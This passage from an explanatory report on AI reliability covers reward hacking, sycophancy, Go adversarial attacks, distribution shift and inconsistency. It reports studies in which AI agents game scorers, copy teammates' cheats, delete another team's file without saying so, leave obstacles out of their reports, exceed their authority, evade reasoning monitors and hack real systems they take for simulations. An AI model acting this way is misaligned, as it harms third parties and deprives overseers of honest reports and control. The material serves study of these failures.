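Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable.

Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that at least one policy can change slightly in every direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies, including those that act at random, qualifies. Two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if at least one is trivial (every policy earns the same average) or the two are equivalent (they rank all the policies in the same order). A proxy that is informative but imperfect is therefore always hackable on such a set.

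For example, a translation service might produce excellent, adequate or useless translations. Customers might rate the three in the right order but score the adequate ones too low.

| Policy | True value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always excellent | 10 | 10 |
| Always adequate | 9 | 2 |
| Always useless | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent half the time, useless half the time | 5 | 5 |

Switching from adequate translations to the random mixture raises the average rating from 2 to 5 and lowers the true value from 9 to 5. The same thing can happen with any imperfect proxy because a policy's average reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. The proxy and true rewards are like two flat, sloping roofs above the same floor. Unless the roofs slope in exactly the same direction, some step across the floor goes up on one and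 down on the other.

If only finitely many policies are available, imperfect proxies can be safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the second theorem by Skalse and colleagues. For any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it, provided that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. If the service had to choose one quality of translation and always deliver it, a rating of 10 for both excellent and adequate translations and 0 for useless ones would be such a proxy. It doesn't distinguish excellent translations from adequate ones, but it never rates a worse translation above a better one. A language model, however, chooses its words at random from probabilities that training adjusts in tiny steps, so the first theorem is closer to its situation.

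The theorem rules out a guarantee that every improvement in the proxy is a real improvement, but it does not show that training will do harm. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition "particularly strict" and offers a narrower guarantee, which compares only a reference policy with the policy that scores best on a repaired proxy. In the translation example, a system that fully maximised its ratings would always produce excellent work, which is also the best outcome.

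For stronger optimisation to cause harm, the highest-scoring behaviour must also be bad and hard to find. Suppose the service could also produce translations that read beautifully but contain errors customers can't detect, with a rating of 11 and a true value of 1. A weak system that never found this behaviour would get its best ratings from excellent work. A stronger one would find it, and the true value of its translations would fall from 10 to 1 while its rating rose.

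### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used one model, the "gold" reward model, in place of human judges. They trained other reward models to imitate its judgments, trained language models to get high scores from the imitations, and then checked the gold scores. Both scores rose at first, but with further training the imitation's score kept rising while the gold score fell.

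For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. More exactly, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The table uses α = 3 and β = 1, which are made-up values.

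| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.5 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 144 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 625 | −5.5 |

The gain is greatest where log d = α/β − 1, which here means d = e², or about 7.4. It falls to zero when d is e times that value. A developer who looked only at the proxy score would see steady progress throughout the table.

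A better proxy delays the decline. If β fell from 1 to 0.75, the peak would move from 7.4 to about 20, and the gain at the peak would double to about 15. Gao and colleagues found that both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so developers could predict how much a larger one would help.

Among the language models being trained, larger ones had better gold scores overall and gained less from training, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models, and their gold scores peaked at about the same distance. In this experiment, greater capability did not lead to more exploitation. But the models were small by current standards and only wrote text, so they had fewer ways to exploit a measure than an agent that can edit files and run programs.

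*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. A simpler curve fitted the results about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the shape. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, which suggests that greater capability removes some crude forms of exploitation.

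### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a familiar result of training on an imperfect measure. Developers want answers that help people, but much of their evidence of what helps comes from people's ratings, and people like to hear that they are right.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer an agreeable answer to a frank one 55% of the time, and the model can't tell from the conversation which kind of rater is asking. It then gets the highest expected rating by agreeing every time, rather than 55% of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can change a model, so it may not get that far, but training still moves it in that direction. Greater capability may not help, because a more capable model can predict more accurately what will please people.

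On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and users soon complained that the new version praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

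The problem extended beyond one company. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 11,587 messages in three sets. The first set contained ordinary requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently meaning 48 percentage points. The second set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

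Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a franker one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some participants described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI did not protect them from its influence.

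Training on these participants' ratings would therefore reward the model that gave them worse advice. The study by Cheng and colleagues did not test how this incentive affects a model, because it did not train one on the ratings. The GPT-4o update provides some evidence of the effect. The study also had no neutral condition, and some of its models, including GPT-4o, are now old.

### Cheating at tasks

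The same problem arises when scoring is automated, as it often is when developers train agents. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing, and a test that checks only a program's output rewards any trick that produces the right output. Che and Wu (2026) found in *Greed Is Learned* that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue a displayed score, such as an account balance, to the detriment of the real task. The habit carried over to subjects that the training had not covered.

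Agents can take forbidden shortcuts even when they understand the rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether five frontier models cheated on tests of their hacking skills. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but all five did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

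The amount of cheating varies widely between models. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheated on 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

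| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios also give agents opportunities to cheat that most everyday tasks lack, so the percentages are not estimates of how often the models cheat in ordinary use.

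A model that rarely cheats may still give a misleading account of its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who isn't told about the missing file will probably assume the job is done. The models could report such obstacles, since OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

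### How cheating spreads among agents

Developers increasingly have agents work in teams, and an agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat when it has access to others' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests was faulty and every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore pass all the tests only by breaking the rules.

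When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. This sentence described how the system scored the work and gave no information about the programming problem. When lone agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

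When the record showed that the system had accepted one team member's cheat, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. Most of the experiments used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but one experiment compared three models with different numbers of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
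| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching the cheat only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record still cheated, probably because it showed them a method that worked. Approval also mattered, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

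Warnings from honest agents helped most if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, and 82% cheated if it was already labelled as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

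The habit did not always last. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, which real projects may not have. But similar behaviour has arisen in research. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents writing mathematical proofs for a computer to check. One found a gap in the grader's list of forbidden commands that let it redefine the symbols in an unproven conjecture to make the statement trivially true. The platform automatically put every accepted proof in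 a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

### Whether understanding people's intentions is enough

Developers could avoid many of these failures if models acted on what people meant. A competent employee does not need a written rule against deleting a colleague's files, and a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can likewise infer that someone who asks for passing tests wants working code. On this view, a specification can be incomplete because the model fills the gaps, which should matter less as its understanding improves.

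Some results fit this prediction. *GPT-6 Astra*, by OpenAI, describes the model as much better at understanding users' intentions than its predecessors. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public use, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

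The differences between companies also suggest that training matters and that capability doesn't inevitably produce cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are both among the strongest public models, yet Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra in Gray Swan's tests. The two models that cheated most are not the most capable ones. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. In Vaid's experiments, Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

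But a good score or ranking on one set of scenarios is weak evidence of how a model will behave in others. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, although it had scored a perfect zero on OpenAI's own test. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's own experiments showed the reverse pattern for Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI models.

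Training a model not to cheat also requires a measure of cheating, which can be imperfect too. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and penalised signs that it intended to cheat. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but could evade monitors of this kind when testers told it to.

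The evidence partly supports the reply. Models in AISI's tests recognised rules and broke them, so understanding alone is not enough, but training can make models act on that understanding far more often. No theorem implies that some minimum rate of cheating must remain. However, a low rate is hard to confirm, because the cheating that survives training is likely to be the kind that developers' measures don't detect. AISI also warns that more capable models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect, so the damage could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

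## Failures in situations unlike the training data

Even if the training score measures exactly what developers want, a system can fail under distribution shift, when the cases it handles in use differ from those in training. A perfect training score doesn't rule out such failures, because many different rules can produce that score but give different results on new cases.

### Different rules that fit the same data

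Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell cows from camels, using 500 photos of cows on grass and 500 of camels on sand. The rules "a hump means a camel" and "sand means a camel" both classify every photo correctly. They would also correctly classify another thousand photos from the same places, so the usual test on photos like these can't reveal which rule the classifier has learned. Which rule it learns depends on its inductive bias, and a background may be easier to learn than a shape.

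Adding a few counterexamples to the training data may not help. If a classifier relies on sand to identify animals and the developer adds ten photos of cows on a beach, it will get those ten wrong at first, but it can correct this by learning a small exception while still relying on sand in other photos.

| Rule | Original 1,000 photos | With ten beach cows added | New photos of cows in a desert |
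|---|---|---|---|
| A hump means a camel | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sand means a camel | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Sand means a camel, unless the sea is visible | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Because the rule about the sea already scores 100% on the training data, even a more powerful learner can't improve its score by switching to the rule about humps.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. One training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the usual tests but behave differently in use. The rule about sand is also a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on familiar cases for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that it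 may be common to artificial and biological learners. A student, for example, might notice that the longest option in a multiple-choice exam is usually right. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), real image classifiers sometimes rely on backgrounds and textures, and can label the same object differently in different surroundings.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Go programs are a useful test of whether such failures also occur in systems that are very good at their task, because the best ones are far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

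KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible future moves. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games, starting with weaker versions. It could check what KataGo's network would output in any position, but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

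The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind on points under the rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, although it was trained with only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

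An adversary trained against the patched version found a different attack. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which used 4,096 visits per move. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. KataGo was also badly calibrated. For most of a typical game it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

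The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a particular weakness. People can exploit the same weakness without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone. Amateurs can also beat such programs this way, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work by the same research group.

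The attack worked well against a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier and weaker one, so the weakness was not simply left over from early training. Wang and colleagues concluded that different versions had different vulnerabilities.

In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, one of KataGo's developers gave a likely explanation. Rings of stones vary in size, in how firmly they are connected and in what they surround, so there are a huge number of possible situations. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but they come up constantly when KataGo plays itself. Rings rarely come up in those games, and what the program learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough.

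An opponent can make a rare situation common. If rings decided one ordinary game in 10,000, this weakness would have almost no effect on KataGo's results against normal players. But an opponent that aims for a ring in every game can still win nearly all of them. A low average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform against someone who is looking for its mistakes.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

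In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of its practice games started from positions containing rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against an updated KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

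- **Practice on ring positions.** They attacked later KataGo networks, which had practised on such positions for more than twice as long.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** They trained KataGo to beat the adversary, trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas and so might misjudge a large ring. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

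They trained new adversaries against each defended program, and every defence failed.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
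| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with several small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions prohibits the recapture. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the rule changed, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. The rule hardly ever affects which move is best, so ignoring it works in nearly every game, but in these positions it leads to a disastrous mistake.

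The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games when its opponent used 512 visits won only 4% when its opponent used 4,096. More search also helped the December 2023 network. FAR.AI's version of *Beyond the Board* reports that the network lost 27% of games to the ring attack when it used 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. The difficulty is finding the attacks. In the nine-round experiment, this took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

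Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. People see only minor differences between the rings and can defend against all of them about equally easily. KataGo seems to have learned something like the exception for beaches, which covered the examples it had practised on, rather than a general understanding of rings.

The vision transformer result is weaker evidence about superhuman systems, because that program plays just below superhuman strength, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Still, the result shows that this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The program lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, even though that adversary had never trained against it.

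A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers may do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that this design reduced the success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games from that attack. But these games came from an existing adversary, and the earlier defences also worked until someone trained a new adversary.

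KataGo began using transformer networks in its main training run in August 2026, and they are stronger than all its earlier networks. Apparently no one has published a test of whether newly trained adversaries can beat them, so the weakness may have shrunk since 2024.

### Whether a general system would have the same weakness

KataGo's network stays fixed while it plays, so it can make the same blunder in its thousandth game as in its first. A person who had lost two rings of stones would start to watch for them. Tseng and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the attack, but impossible to tell KataGo, because it doesn't understand language. A general system could read the explanation, recognise the pattern and change its strategy during the game. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defence that keeps updating as adversaries learn might work better than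 the ones they tried.

Adapting during a game may not be enough. If a system forgets each conversation when it ends, an attacker can keep trying until an attack works and then use it on every other copy. Thinking for longer also has limits. KataGo searches ahead before it moves, but the search relies on the same network that misjudges rings. A language model that checks its own reasoning may likewise miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. A general system also has to handle far more kinds of situation than a Go program, which only has to choose legal moves.

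The Go results show that a system can be superhuman at a task and still fail in ways a beginner could avoid. They leave open whether a system that could learn from its defeats would keep losing.

### Models that mistook real systems for a simulation

Frontier models can reason about whether a situation is unfamiliar, but they can also reach the wrong conclusion. Anthropic described four incidents of this kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models were being tested on their hacking skills and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

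The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. After 72%, it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and after the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real. When the reasoning did acknowledge that something looked like the real internet, it concluded one step later that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems.

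Mythos 5 was therefore capable of interpreting the evidence correctly, whereas KataGo's network seems not to have learned to recognise rings reliably. Anthropic paused copies of the incident at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to a harmful plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 of 1,881, it did so in about 15%.

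Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the plan. Adding stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, with or without the extra evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was real and not a copy stopped it from carrying out the original plan. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

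A second model, which Anthropic had not released, tried much harder to find out where it was. It ran experiments and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning, then wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet. During the investigation, it interpreted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each piece on its own interpreted 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When asked whether its reasoning had been biased, it always at least partly agreed, and in 28% of its answers it also changed its conclusion to say that the internet was real.

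Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It realised it had found a real company's website, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. In 75% of its answers, it said it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, and whether the permission covered a real company's live systems, it always conceded it had none.

Unfamiliarity is probably part of the explanation. Assuming that everything is simulated works well in an ordinary hacking exercise, much as assuming that sand means a camel works on photos from a desert. But Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

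The models also tended to continue what they were doing. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. When Anthropic gave the unreleased model a way to end the task without a penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its original target. Anthropic did not find a single root cause in the models' training.

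### The case that unfamiliar situations will become less of a problem

People who expect these failures to decline have two main arguments. The first is that developers train models on increasingly varied material, so fewer situations are completely new. A model trained on text about camels has learned that they have humps wherever they are, so it is less likely than the toy classifier to be misled by sand. The second is that a capable model can reason its way through a situation it has never seen, much as a traveller can work out the signs and tickets on an unfamiliar railway.

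Recent results in mathematics support the second argument. When AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, they found a new algorithm, so they can't have memorised it. Success on published tests doesn't seem to depend much on memorising the questions either, at least for factual knowledge, since models do about equally well on Artificial Analysis' public and private questions.

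Judgement in unfamiliar situations is also improving. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more kinds of alignment exercise to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not part of the training, whereas KataGo's practice on ring positions did not transfer in this way.

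These results have limits. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet. In one replay of the unreleased model's incident, Opus 5 backed down less often than the original model. GPT-6 Astra's conflicting results showed that good behaviour on one set of tests doesn't always carry over to another. Small changes to a familiar problem can still affect reasoning models' answers, as irrelevant numbers did in Kraishan's experiment.

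Models may do better on new mathematical problems than in new practical situations partly because a computer can check proofs, rejecting many faulty attempts before accepting a correct one, however unfamiliar the problem is. Anthropic's models got no comparable signal that their theory about a simulated internet was wrong, and they had already caused harm by the time they might have found out.

### Better systems get harder work

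Even if models become better at handling unfamiliar situations, they may face more of them, because people give more capable systems newer and harder tasks. An agent that works alone for a day may encounter many things its developers never thought to test, while a program that answers questions about train times rarely encounters anything strange. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

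If u is the share of a system's tasks that are unfamiliar, then

overall error rate = (1 − u) × (error rate on familiar tasks) + u × (error rate on unfamiliar tasks)

Suppose an old system fails on 1% of familiar tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and a new system halves both rates. If 5% of tasks are unfamiliar, the overall error rate falls from 1.95% to about 0.98%. But if people trust the new system with more ambitious work, so that 30% of its tasks are unfamiliar, its error rate is 3.35%, which is higher than the old system's even though the new one is more reliable on both kinds of task.

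## Inconsistent answers, and whether intelligence removes them

A model can answer a simple, familiar question correctly and get it wrong a minute later, because it picks its words partly at random. Such mistakes can be harder to guard against than consistent ones, since a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

### Easy questions asked many times

Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of reliability in November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three variations that keep the same logic but change the wording, objects or layout.

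Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly on all four attempts, for 16 right answers in total. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt but passed only 80.5% to 92.4% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of families.

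The family score is lower partly because 16 attempts give a model more chances to make a mistake. If every answer had the same independent chance p of being right, a model would pass a family with probability p¹⁶. For Astra, this is 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. Its actual score was much higher, so its mistakes must cluster in certain families.

The same figures show roughly how strong the clustering is. Sixteen answers from Astra contain an average of 16 × 0.022 = 0.35 mistakes. All the mistakes fall in the 7.6% of families that it fails, so the failed families average about 0.35/0.076 = 4.6 mistakes each. If the mistakes were independent, Astra would fail 30% of families, with an average of only 1.2 mistakes in each. Astra therefore seems almost perfectly reliable on most of the exam, with a few weak spots where it gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong.

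Even in those weak areas, Astra is usually right. When a model needed only one success in four attempts to get credit for a question, all five of the best models scored 100%. Their errors are thus partly systematic, because they recur on the same kinds of question, and partly random, because the models get those questions right on other attempts.

Most of the weak spots involve pictures. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The two largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects, at 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. If a model misreads a picture, reasoning longer from that misreading may not help much.

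A model can also know more facts than another and be less reliable on easy questions. Claude Fable 5.2 answered more factual questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon in Artificial Analysis' test, but it passed fewer of the families in Humanity's First Exam (73.7%, compared with 80.5% for Carbon).

These scores do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong. They tried each original question four times on each of five models from the first half of 2026, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. Suppose there are 10,000 families of easy questions and models never fail on 9,500 of them. A model that fails 40 of the other 500 would fail 8% of an exam made up of those 500, but only 0.4% of all 10,000.

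Human raters also made mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the exam kept only original questions that at least three of the four raters got right. The best models scored higher on a single attempt, but this does not show that they were more consistent, because the raters' score comes from one attempt and the family score requires 16 correct answers.

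### Repeated questions and repeated tasks

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a similar test using questions that matter to the public. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then assessed the answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

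The chatbots gave reliable answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive ones. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other mistakes were more regular, so asking again the next day would not reliably expose them. Several models described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current.

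A chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next for reasons other than random word choice. The company may have updated the chatbot overnight, or a chatbot that searches the web may have found a different page. Whatever the cause, two people who ask the same question on different days can form different beliefs about their rights.

Agents that carry out whole tasks are also inconsistent. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on highly structured tasks and hardly at all on open-ended ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in different orders and with very different amounts of computing power.

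An agent can be highly accurate and still be unreliable. If it has an independent 90% chance of completing a task on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in four attempts 99.99% of the time, but all four times only 66% of the time. A developer who runs it until it works will therefore think more highly of it than a customer who needs it to work every day.

Researchers at Princeton University also measured whether agents could predict their own failures. The agents' calibration had noticeably improved, but their ability to tell which tasks they would complete had improved on some tests and worsened on others. An agent can be well calibrated and still lack this ability. If it completes 70% of its tasks and says it is 70% confident about every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

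The two sets of results give different impressions of whether greater capability makes models more consistent. In Humanity's First Exam, the scores of frontier models and of smaller, faster ones ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so some models are far more consistent than others on the same questions. Princeton University's results suggest that consistency does not necessarily improve as fast as accuracy, especially when an agent can do a task in many ways.

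### How small error rates compound

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a task has n steps that must all be right, and each is right with independent probability p, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would have a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

| Steps done correctly | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
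| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
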